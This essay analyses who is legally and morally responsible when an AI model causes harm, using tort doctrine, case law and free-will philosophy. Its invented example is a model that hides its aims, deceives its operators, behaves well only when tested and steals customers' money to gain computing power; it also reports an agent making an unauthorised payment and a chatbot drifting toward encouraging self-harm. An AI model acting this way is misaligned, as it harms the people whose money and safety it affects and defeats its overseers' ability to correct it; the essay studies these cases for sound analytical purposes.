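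This is close to the opposite of the instrument view. The law treats the sailor as a wrongdoer, not a tool, but still holds his employer liable because of their relationship and the wrong's link to his work. Someone could agree with everything Hart and Honoré wrote about free acts and still make the employer pay. If a model really could choose to steal, this would be the natural rule for the company that put it to work.

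Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI because it needs a wrongdoer whom the law recognises. *Operational Agency* points out that an agent in American law must consent to act for the principal and owe duties of loyalty, which only a legal person can do. English law has a similar problem. In a July 2026 statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, ruled out vicarious liability for what an AI does because an AI is not a legal person. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce expects ordinary contract and tort law to cover most cases.

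According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Autonomy therefore counts against developers, even though it might seem to distance them from the harm. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

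### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, try to keep the useful part of an employer's liability without requiring a guilty employee. They start from rules that depend on what somebody intended or knew. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot falsely accuses a senator of crimes, perhaps nobody had that state of mind, and a company could then escape liability by using software to communicate in place of people.

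Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to assign responsibility without establishing what an AI actually intended. Courts could presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore its intentions and ask whether the people who designed, trained and ran it took reasonable care. The law often considers a person's actual state of mind to protect human freedom, since people who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake would say less, but software has no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin conclude that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI instead of a human agent.

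The presumption could backfire in a dispute about intervening acts. If a court declared that the model intended to take the customers' money, the company's lawyers might answer that someone else's intentional act breaks the chain of responsibility. Ayres and Balkin would reject this, because they attribute intentions to AI only to hold people liable, and they say that the programs are "not the responsible actors". They also limit their claim that AI lacks human-like intentions to the systems "we currently have".

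Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Citing experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and developed new strategies, they argue that courts should sometimes do so for the purpose of a particular legal rule. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would then attribute the conduct to people or institutions without making the AI a legal person. Their position differs from the view that AI is like a bent wire, because a wire has no conduct for a court to classify.

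*Operational Agency* proposes a way to trace responsibility for an AI's actions back to people. In its example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI sets up a team of other AIs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the AIs, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Under the paper's "permeable legal fiction", the court would examine the AI as if it were an agent, but only to gather evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals are evidence of those people's intent, what it could predict is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

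The evidence about foresight and care would be useful against the hypothetical company, which released its model despite worrying test results. Inferring the developers' intent from the model's goals is much less reliable. It works when the developers specified the harmful goal, as when they reward a system for getting around copyright protections. But if a model has come to pursue computing power although nobody meant to reward that, the inference would wrongly treat the developers as wanting what they feared.

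### Causing an aim without intending it

Hilbert's trace has the same weakness. It shows that people's choices are factual causes of whatever a model does, but defenders of the free-act view never denied that. If Hilbert wants to show that responsibility follows intention, the developers' intention has to extend to the harm, and often it doesn't.

Sometimes a system pursues the goal people gave it by means that none of them considered. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". Her point concerns means that a person takes, so it is fair against a bomber who claims to have intended only the victory. But in the invented example, the company may have chosen the end, such as completing more tasks, while the model came up with theft as the means.

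Sometimes a model learns the wrong goal in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Suppose that whenever the invented model did well in training, it also gathered extra computing power. A model that aims to finish its tasks and a model that aims to gather computing power would earn the same high scores, so the developers could not tell from the scores which one they had trained. After release, completing tasks and gathering computing power no longer go together, and the model that aims to gather computing power empties the accounts.

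Hilbert mentions goal misgeneralization and replies that such behaviour results from human intentions interacting with a training environment. That is surely right, but people don't intend everything that results from their intentions. A school that rewards only exam marks will get some cheating. The cheating results from the school's policy, and the school may deserve criticism for it, but it didn't intend its pupils to cheat.

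The exception Hilbert allows is also too narrow for any human adult to qualify, because nobody replaces all their desires with new ones that don't come from their genes, parents or teachers. He compares his layers to bringing up a child, from the parents' choice of language and values to the rules at school, but the effects of an upbringing remain traceable long after parents stop being responsible for what their child does.

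A defender of the instrument view could reply that no parent scores a child's every response and adjusts the child's brain until the scores go up. That difference does give developers more to answer for. But it is a difference in degree of control, and someone can have a great deal of control over a process without intending its result.

### Liability for a foreseeable kind of harm

Hilbert has a better reply, which works even if no one intended the theft. He argues that people are liable if their deliberate decisions made this category of output a foreseeable risk of the system they chose to run. Liability, he writes, "does not require that someone intended a *specific* output".

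His example is a chatbot that told a teenager who had fallen in love with it to "come home to me as soon as possible". The boy killed himself. Although nobody had given the chatbot the objective of encouraging suicide, the company had designed it to keep up an intimate relationship and had offered it to vulnerable users without adequate safeguards. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against the company. According to *Operational Agency*, the judge distinguished what the chatbot said from how the company had designed it.

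*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* likewise argues that a developer should not escape responsibility just because a harm came about by a new or obscure route. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the category of harm, since almost anyone could foresee that an AI might do some damage, but nobody could have foreseen these particular transfers on that day.

The reply preserves the customers' claim for compensation, but it no longer relies on the model being an instrument. The company is liable because it ran a risk it should have recognised, as it would be if it had released a tiger or hired a known thief. If the model were simply the company's tool, the company would have stolen 40 million dollars. Ignoring a foreseeable danger is instead negligence or recklessness, which may be enough for a civil claim but would not normally support a conviction for theft.

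This view also doesn't guarantee that somebody will be liable. *Operational Agency* accepts that developers are not at fault for unforeseeable emergent behaviour, provided that poor safeguards didn't enable it and the AI's own records hadn't shown the risk. The invented company could hardly use that defence after seeing its test results, but a more careful company might. Hilbert would call the chain in that case very attenuated rather than broken, but customers who had lost their savings might still have nobody to hold liable.

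## The view that responsibility follows the risk the developers took

Hilbert's fallback argument is that a company should answer for the kinds of harm it could foresee from the system it chose to run. This draws on a view that lawyers developed long before AI. On this view, a court first identifies the danger that made the earlier conduct wrongful, then checks whether the harm that followed was an example of it. A later actor's free choice doesn't settle who is responsible. If leaving a door unlocked is careless because a thief might come in, the thief's choice to steal does little to excuse the person who left it unlocked.

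Hart and Honoré hold a person who leaves a door unlocked responsible for a theft only as an exception to their general rule. On the risk view, that responsibility follows from the ordinary rule, which applies to a thief in much the same way as to a storm or a careless driver.

### A decorator, a yacht and a house full of squatters

The unlocked door example comes from *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 Court of Appeal case. A householder's wife left a decorator alone in the house. He went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and while he was away a thief walked in and stole valuables. The decorator's lawyer cited Lord Sumner, a judge in an earlier case, who had said that even a person at fault is not generally responsible for an injury that a stranger "deliberately chooses to do". The court still held the decorator liable, because his carelessness was a failure to guard against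 "the very thing that in fact happened".

This didn't excuse the thief. As a summary of *Stansbie v Troman* explains, a court trying the thief would say that his deliberate act caused the loss, without mentioning the door. A court deciding whether the decorator should pay would say that the decorator's negligence caused it, because he had a duty to keep thieves out. Both statements can be true because they concern the responsibility of different people.

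In *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a much larger loss. According to the owner of an empty cinema in Leeds, a visiting architect switched off the alarm and left a street door unlocked for about an hour while he looked round the dark building. An intruder got in, and later that day a fire destroyed the roof and the interior. The owner sued the architect's firm for about £6.5 million. The trial judge threw out the claim because the firm had neither started the fire nor supplied the means of starting it. The appeal judges restored the claim because they could not distinguish the case from the decorator's. They decided only that the claim was arguable.

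*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), a House of Lords case, concerned people the defendant was supposed to be controlling. In September 1962 three officers took a group of young offenders to work on Brownsea Island, in Poole Harbour. Seven of them escaped during the night. They boarded a yacht and set it moving. It hit a second yacht, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department in charge of the officers.

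The young men had acted on purpose, but the House of Lords held that the officers could still owe the owners a duty of care. Lord Reid thought that such behaviour had to be "very likely to happen", not merely possible. It was very likely in this case because the young men needed a boat to escape from the island.

In *Lamb v Camden London Borough Council* (1981), the council broke a water pipe outside a woman's house, and the damage forced her to move out. While the house stood empty, squatters moved in and did more damage. The Court of Appeal held that the council did not have to pay for what the squatters had done.

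Summaries of *Lamb v Camden LBC* give different reasons for the decision, partly because the three judges did. One student summary states that the squatting was not foreseeable, which is odd, because it adds that squatting was common in Camden at the time. Another states that the damage was too remote and that the likelihood of squatting was not the correct test. Lord Denning thought it was the owner's job to keep squatters out and to insure against them. Lord Justice Oliver doubted that a reasonable person would have foreseen squatters as a likely result of breaking a pipe. Lord Justice Watkins relied on an instinctive feeling that the damage was too remote.

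The scope of the risk explains the result better, though the judges didn't put it that way. Breaking a water pipe is careless because the escaping water may damage a building. People lock doors to keep thieves out, and officers watch young offenders to stop them escaping, but nobody looks after water pipes to keep squatters out. If the council had promised to board up the empty house and then forgotten, it would have been careless in a different way, because squatters would have been the risk it should have guarded against.

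### The American rules

This idea appears in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. Courts often follow the Institute's Restatements, although they don't have to. Section 449 covers conduct that is negligent partly because someone else is likely to act in a certain way. If that person does so, the negligent party is still liable, even if the later act was a crime.

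The Restatement (Third) has a broader version. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct, as when a man hands his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk. Under section 34, when another person's independent act or a force of nature also helped to cause the harm, the careless party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

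Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, use an example that shows how far this is from Hart and Honoré's view. A manufacturer carelessly builds a car that can stall without warning, and it stalls on a railway crossing. In one version, a train driver has plenty of time to stop but is in a foul mood and hits the car on purpose. In another, a sinkhole swallows the car. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability in both versions because neither murderous train drivers nor sinkholes are among the dangers that make it careless to build a car that stalls. Hart and Honoré would treat the driver's malice as important in itself, but under section 34 it matters only because it was so unlikely.

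Judges once used the idea of a superseding cause to dismiss claims before a jury heard them. The Restatement (Third) leaves most of these questions to juries, which can divide damages by percentage between the careless party and the later wrongdoer.

The test also applies outside negligence. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about compensation for a victim of child abuse images, the U.S. Supreme Court said that lawyers often explain proximate cause in terms of foreseeability or the scope of the risk. According to the passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Scope of the Risk*, the requirement excludes harms better described as "mere fortuity".

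### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

When lawyers first applied these rules to large AI models, they usually had a human in mind as the later wrongdoer. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND guide for developers and policymakers by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, dealt with intervening agency together with third-party misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also considered at length what should happen when the model itself behaves like a criminal.

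Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which can do many different jobs. Most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace negligence with a stricter rule, such as one that makes developers pay for harm however careful they were. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a strong reason to withhold abilities that are useful to almost everyone else. A negligence rule lets a court weigh those benefits against the danger.

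That argument is weaker when the model itself commits the crime. Teaching people to program is worthwhile even if a few of them turn to crime, but hardly anyone benefits from a model's tendency to deceive its operators. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this, since he thinks it plausible that victims of an egregious malfunction should be able to recover damages without separately proving fault.

He also argues that a court should judge the developer's conduct, not the model's. Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model passes on a wrong answer from a database that the developer supplied. The user falls ill. The model's reliance on the database may have been reasonable even if the developer was careless in supplying it. A rule that made the developer liable only if the model had been "negligent" would therefore miss the developer's carelessness. Ramakrishnan is writing mainly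 about duty and proof, but the same point applies to intervening acts, because a court that judges the developer's carelessness need not decide whether the model was to blame.

Negligence law has a serious gap, though, and might not cover the customers in the invented example. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, AI developers already owe everyone they foreseeably endanger a general duty to take care not to injure them or damage their property, but their duties regarding other losses are more limited. American courts seldom make a careless person compensate a stranger who has lost only money.

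Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and repeats what sound like market tips, and someone buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was easy to foresee. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose model defrauds strangers is in the same position. The customers in the invented example would have a stronger case if they had a contract with the company, or another relationship that gave rise to a duty. Without one, they could lose before the court considered intervening acts.

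Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill the gap with a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank over money an outsider lost to a fraud by one of the bank's employees. The bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was especially likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI developer is even closer to the wrongdoer, because it will have "made—not merely engaged—the agent perpetrating the fraud".

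Most of the evidence about a developer's care is inside the company, so he also proposes a way to make carelessness easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow similar inferences when a product plainly malfunctions. But these are proposals, and a court might well decide that the legislature should create any new duty of this kind.

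### Yao's category of autonomous drift

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) approaches the subject through the plans that people share with AI agents. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorised the payment, but it was still a way of pursuing what he had asked for.

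Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an agent changes its own intermediate goals, or acts in ways nobody approved, without checking with the user. The main example is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, although none of the user's requests call for it.

To decide who should pay for drift, Yao borrows from the law on employees. An employer is generally liable if a delivery driver causes an accident after taking a slightly longer route (a "detour"), but not if the driver has abandoned the round for personal business (a "frolic"). Yao compares drift to a frolic, so the user's liability ends. The developer is liable under product liability law, without proof of negligence, because it designed a system that could abandon the shared plan without having to check with anyone.

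The analogy does not by itself support holding the developer liable. An employer is not liable for an employee's frolic, so a developer in the employer's place would not be liable either. Yao avoids this by putting the user in that place and arguing separately that the developer is liable because the danger of drift was built into the design. This is a scope-of-risk argument, since it treats drift as the harm that made the design defective rather than as an outside event that interrupted the developer's responsibility.

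Courts would determine whether an agent had drifted by reading its log, which records its instructions, stated subgoals and actions. Suppose the model in the invented example had been working on a large calculation for its operators, and the log showed that it stole the money to buy the computers it needed to finish. The theft would be an unauthorised means to an authorised end, like the Davos sponsorship. If nothing in the log connected the theft to any task, the theft would be drift. In either case, Yao would look first to the company, which built the model and decided what it could do without approval.

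But a model that hides its aims may record innocent subgoals. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, which is sensible but doesn't cover a complete log full of false explanations. The bank transfers would still be in the log, but it might be hard to tell whether the model took the money for its task or for something else.

### The test applied to the invented company

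To apply the scope-of-risk test to the 40 million dollars, a court would first have to identify what was wrong with the release. The company's mistake was to give the model access to customers' accounts without finding out what the model's aims were, even though the company's own tests suggested that the model was hiding them. Building a powerful model or releasing one quickly is not wrongful in itself.

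Hidden aims are dangerous because the people in charge can't correct what they can't see, and because the model may use any access it has to pursue them. The risk therefore includes the model deceiving its operators, misusing accounts, stealing data and resisting shutdown.

On this view, the developers' responsibility doesn't cover everything that might go wrong after the release. If the model had been working honestly and misplaced a decimal point in a customer's payment, the error wouldn't have happened without the release, but the warning about hidden aims had nothing to do with arithmetic, just as Dr Khan's advice about haemophilia had nothing to do with autism. The customer would have to show that the company had been careless in some other way, for example by failing to check how the model handled payments.

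The theft is clearly one of the harms that made the release wrongful. As *Derdiarian* showed, courts don't usually require the details of a harm to be foreseeable, so the company probably couldn't avoid responsibility by objecting that nobody could have predicted the amount stolen or that the model would spend it on computing power. In the cinema case, the Court of Appeal thought the owner could arguably recover for the fire even if nobody could have foreseen that an intruder would burn down the whole building.

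This reasoning doesn't depend on what the model is. If the model was as free as the thief in *Stansbie*, the company is in the decorator's position, and if it was only a complicated machine, the company released a defective machine after a warning. The customers therefore don't need to prove anything about the model's mind, so a court can apply this view much more easily than either alternative.

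The result would be less clear if the warning had been weaker. Suppose the tests had shown only that the model exaggerated its success at programming tasks. Someone who calls this dishonesty will see the theft as a more serious case of it, while someone who calls it unreliable reporting will think the theft had a different cause. The legal test doesn't specify which description to use, so two juries might reasonably disagree.

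AI cases also differ from the older ones in practice because a jury can't make a model pay a share of the damages. Unless another person or company had also been careless, the developer would probably owe the whole amount.

### A careful developer

This view holds developers responsible only if their first act was wrongful, so it has the same gap as Hilbert's fallback argument. If the company had tested the model for months, restricted its access to accounts and found nothing worrying, it would have taken no wrongful risk and would not be liable in negligence for the theft.

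*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that current American law does too little to reduce AI risk, partly because victims have to prove negligence, and recommends strict liability. Ramakrishnan's proposal about malfunctions would help customers get their case to a jury, but the jury could still decide that the company had been careful. Yao's approach would help them more if a court accepted that the model was a defectively designed product. However, Ramakrishnan points out that product liability generally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it may not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally.

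The focus on carelessness can also discourage developers from looking for problems. In the invented example, the test results are the customers' best evidence. A company that ran fewer tests would have fewer damaging results to hand over. Failing to test can itself be negligent, but the customers would then have to show what a proper test would have found. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, so he thinks regulators need to oversee testing before any harm occurs.

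### Why courts hesitate

Goldberg and Zipursky object that the Restatement (Third) does not describe what American courts do. If increasing the risk of someone else's wrongdoing were ordinary negligence, they argue, liability would spread very widely. A woman who knows her former boyfriend is violently jealous might have to pay damages if she met a date at a bar in their small town and the former boyfriend attacked the date. An Iowa court rejected a claim on similar facts. A federal appeals court also dismissed a building owner's claim against a fertilizer manufacturer after terrorists bombed the buildings.

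According to Ramakrishnan, the Restatement's commentary is also somewhat cautious. Car dealers can foresee that a few customers will drive badly, but courts have held that dealers needn't check whether customers have valid licences. The commentary therefore recommends that judges consider public policy before letting juries hear whole categories of claims about ordinary business.

English courts are cautious too. In *Perl v Camden* (1984), burglars entered a council's poorly secured property, knocked a hole in the wall and stole from the basement next door. The council was not liable, even though there had been burglaries there before. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a company left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key in the ignition. Someone took it and, hours later, ran over and killed a woman. Her husband's claim against the company failed. The judges in *Rushbond* found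 *Topp* difficult to classify, but they clearly distinguished an owner like the council in *Perl*, which had done nothing about its own property, from the architect, who had made a secure building insecure.

Criminal courts are even more cautious. A scope-of-risk test, like Feinberg's test, would tend to support the manslaughter conviction that the House of Lords quashed in *Kennedy*, since the danger to users is surely one reason supplying heroin is wrong. The view therefore fits compensation claims much better than it fits English homicide law.

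The reasons for caution are weaker for claims against AI developers than they first appear. The invented company did far more to create the danger than a car dealer does by selling a car to a bad driver. The company could still argue that the model was an independent wrongdoer. But if the model is not a responsible agent, Goldberg and Zipursky's objection doesn't apply, because they defend special rules for cases in which the defendant's conduct led to the victim's injury through someone else's wrongdoing.

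## Whether a trained AI can act freely, and who answers if it does

A court that looks only at the risk a company took can decide the case of the stolen 40 million dollars without asking what kind of thing the model is, but one that follows Hart and Honoré has to ask, because on their view the company escapes responsibility only if the model acted freely. Their rule requires a more ordinary kind of freedom than the kind most philosophical arguments about free will address, so a judge may not have to settle those arguments to apply it.

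### How much freedom the rule needs

When the House of Lords held that Marco Bosque had freely injected himself, the judges considered his age and what he knew, not whether the laws of physics had determined what he would do. The philosopher Christian List points out in *Can AI systems have free will* (2025) that courts generally judge freedom this way. They distinguish a planned crime from the harm a sleepwalker does, and a competent adult from someone who is drunk or acting under a compulsion. No judge asks whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or chose everything that shaped their character, and if the law required that, nobody would ever be guilty.

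So the company's defence doesn't fail merely because its model is a computer program. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 percent of professional philosophers took a similar view of people. They called themselves compatibilists, which means they think people could have free will even if earlier causes determine everything that happens.

But the rule requires more than a free choice. On Moore's list of conditions, the later actor must also be a responsible agent, which a small child isn't. A model might likewise be able to choose without being a responsible agent.

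### List's three conditions

List thinks anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which means it pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, or more than one thing it could do. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. For example, I have control over raising my arm to vote if I wouldn't have raised it without intending to vote, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

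To decide whether an AI meets these conditions, List adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that anything we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is an agent. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it is simpler to describe its switch than to say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. List says the same about a chess computer. But if a system is so complex that nobody can explain its behaviour without mentioning goals and choices, he thinks we have good reason to believe it really makes choices.

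The condition about alternative possibilities looks like the hardest for a computer to meet, because if the complete state of its circuits fixes what it does next, it seems that it couldn't have done anything else. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of the circuits may allow only one next step, but many different circuit states fit the description "a model that wants computing power and has access to bank accounts", and they don't all lead to the same act. He thinks free will requires open options only at the level where we describe agents.

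A sceptic can fairly object that the model's options look open only because the description leaves out details. But the same objection applies to people, since a complete description of Bosque's brain might also have allowed only one next step. Anyone who accepts that Bosque could have refused the syringe needs some other reason to deny that a model could have left the money alone.

List also does not think a free agent has to be hard to predict. His friends know he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order something non-alcoholic in a restaurant, but he still chooses what to drink.

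In the invented example, the most natural explanation of the theft is that the model was trying to get computing power and acted as though its operators would stop it if they knew. Investigators could test this explanation by running copies of the model in slightly different situations, which they can't do with a human thief. If the copies stopped stealing once they had enough computing power, and hid the transfers only from people who could block them, that would be fairly good evidence of causal control. But the investigators would have to make sure the copies couldn't tell they were being tested.

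### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed testing whether the process behind an act responds to reasons, which is closer to what matters in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, they want a standard that an ordinary wrongdoer can meet but a person with a bizarre compulsion can't.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with a woman called Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz so much that she wouldn't stop for $100. She would stop for $1,000, because she needs the money. If she would also stop for any larger sum, and for other comparable incentives, she is responding to reasons in a sane pattern. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, the pattern isn't sane. She can be responsible without acting on every good reason. If she heard that her mother had had a serious accident, admitted that she ought to go and help, and carried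 on dancing, she would be to blame for recognising the reason and not acting on it.

A model that behaves well only when tested seems to meet much of this standard, because it responds to the chance of getting caught. But Fischer and Ravizza also require some response to moral reasons, and a model's caution about detection doesn't show that. Investigators would have to find out whether it would ever leave an account alone because the owner needed the money for surgery. The model's own explanations wouldn't be enough evidence, since it might explain well why stealing from that customer is worse and still do it every time.

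They add an ownership condition, which requires people to take responsibility for how they make decisions by seeing that their choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly blame them. People must also come to see themselves this way by appropriate means, which rules out brainwashing and trickery. A model's own words are almost no evidence that it meets this condition. A chatbot will readily say that it takes full responsibility for a mistake, but its developer could have trained it to say so, or to say the opposite. A company that expected to be sued would have reason to prefer a model that accepts the blame.

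### Whether current AI agents qualify

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that AI agents built on language models already meet List's three conditions for free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Martela thinks people have to assume that both have free will to understand and predict their behavior, and that the same is true of currently available agents built on language models. He says moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI.

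The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. One of his two agents is imaginary and has only the abilities the story gives it. He also says that free will isn't sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one into it. It would be odd for an agent without a moral compass to take over its developer's moral responsibility.

List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he says that moral responsibility also requires moral agency, including the ability to think in moral terms. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but courts don't hold them responsible for what they do.

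Many other writers reject even the more limited claim. List notes that most earlier work on free will in AI reached more negative conclusions, partly because it set stricter conditions. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders thought that free will requires special internal states that machines lack, though they were willing to call some machines moral agents without it. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, defines an agent as an entity that things can be "up to", and questions whether language models qualify. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, objects that List's framework leaves unclear what a system's functional autonomy shows.

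Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots act only in collaboration with the people who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do. List replies that an AI that needs a person to start it may still make choices while it is working, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had listed in advance. Nyholm's description fits a self-driving car that waits for a destination much better than it fits the invented model, whose operators weren't managing the theft and didn't know about it.

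The company could therefore reasonably argue that its model chose to steal, at least in List's undemanding sense, but showing that the model was a responsible agent would be much harder.

### The objection that developers gave the AI its goals

Even if the company showed both, its customers could still object that it made the model what it is by choosing the data it was trained on and how it was scored in training. It seems strange to say that responsibility stops at an agent whose whole character someone else produced.

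Philosophers have a version of this worry about human beings. Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) sets it out in four cases. In each case, a man called Professor Plum commits a murder.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum from moment to moment by stimulating his brain, but his thinking still meets the usual conditions for responsibility.
2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum long ago, and he has led an apparently normal life until the day of the murder.
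3. Nobody has tampered with Plum's brain, but the people who raised him indoctrinated him throughout his childhood and youth.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible for the murder when the neuroscientists control him directly. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next matters, so Plum isn't responsible even after a normal upbringing. In every case, Pereboom argues, the murder traces back entirely to conditions beyond Plum's control.

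In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, arranging its atoms so that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be a sensible adult who thinks carefully about what he does. The argument's premises are that he still isn't responsible, because of how Diana made him, and that he doesn't differ in any important way from anyone else in a world where earlier causes determine everything. The conclusion is that nobody in such a world is responsible for anything.

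Both arguments are too broad for a court. If they work, Bosque's choice was no more free than Plum's, and no human act ever breaks the chain of responsibility. The customers might welcome that result, but a judge who wants to keep the rule for humans would need to find something that makes a designed agent different.

Some philosophers deny that another person's plans make a difference to responsibility. Harry Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator could give someone a new character, and says the person would then be responsible for what they did with it. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether those circumstances include someone else's plans. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer replaces the goddess with ordinary parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie intending him to do a certain thing thirty years later. Their intention doesn't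 seem to affect whether the grown man is responsible for doing it. Cova concludes in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions don't support the zygote argument, so they may not share Mele's starting point either.

Others think a person's history matters. Mele also imagines a woman, Beth, who is brainwashed overnight into a near psychological copy of a very different woman, Ann. The next day they both do the same thing, but only Ann seems to do it freely. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of a sweet child whose parents beat the sweetness into her. He thinks her values aren't really hers, because she acquired them in a way that left her unable to examine or reject them. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) offers a newer explanation of what is wrong with Plum. On this account, he still has the ability to think and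 act rationally, but the neuroscientists' interference masks it, which keeps it from showing as it otherwise would.

### How training differs from these stories

The manipulators in these stories get what they want, since the neuroscientists make Plum a murderer on purpose and Diana designs Ernie to do exactly what he does. A misaligned AI, however, is something its developers were trying to avoid. The invented company wanted a model that would leave customers' money alone, and the theft would not have happened if the company could have chosen the model's aims as precisely as Diana chose Ernie's atoms.

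That difference matters to some of the replies. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom mentions a prominent reply that people are responsible for an act only if nobody intentionally manipulated them into it. This would excuse Plum, but not a model that stole against its developers' wishes. The result is less peculiar than it sounds, because the law already treats someone who unknowingly carries out a poisoner's plan differently from someone who ruins the plan of a person who meant well.

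By Pereboom's reasoning, the developers' wishes make no difference to whether the model is to blame. It had no more control over its training than Plum had over the neuroscientists who manipulated him, and it would be equally excused if its aims had arisen by accident.

Theories that emphasise history give a mixed answer. Beth had values of her own before anyone brainwashed her, whereas a new model has none for training to overwrite, so it is more like Ernie. Haji's example is more troubling, because a training process that penalises every unkind answer looks rather like beating sweetness into a child. By his standard, the model's kindness might be less its own than its drive to acquire computing power, which nobody deliberately put there. That lack of intent removes one reason for saying the drive isn't the model's own, but it falls well short of showing that the model chose it, since the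 model didn't adopt the drive after thinking it over.

There may also be a position between guilt and innocence. The encyclopedia reports that Fischer has accepted that Plum is morally responsible in the first three cases, but denies that he is blameworthy, because he was manipulated. Gary Watson described a similar ambivalence about a real man, Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys after a childhood of abuse. Watson thought that learning about this history makes people less sure how to blame Harris, though he didn't suggest that it made Harris incapable of responsible choice.

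### Why the model's responsibility need not reduce the company's

Even if the model was fully responsible for the theft, the company wouldn't automatically be less responsible. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that a harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide up, although people often talk as though it does. On his view, more responsibility for one party doesn't have to mean less for everyone else.

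When two hunters each shoot a third through the heart, neither can claim to be only half responsible because the other fired too. The same is true when one person leads another into a crime. Someone who hires a killer is no less guilty if the killer was sane, well informed and eager. If Ernie did something terrible, people could blame him and also blame Diana for arranging it.

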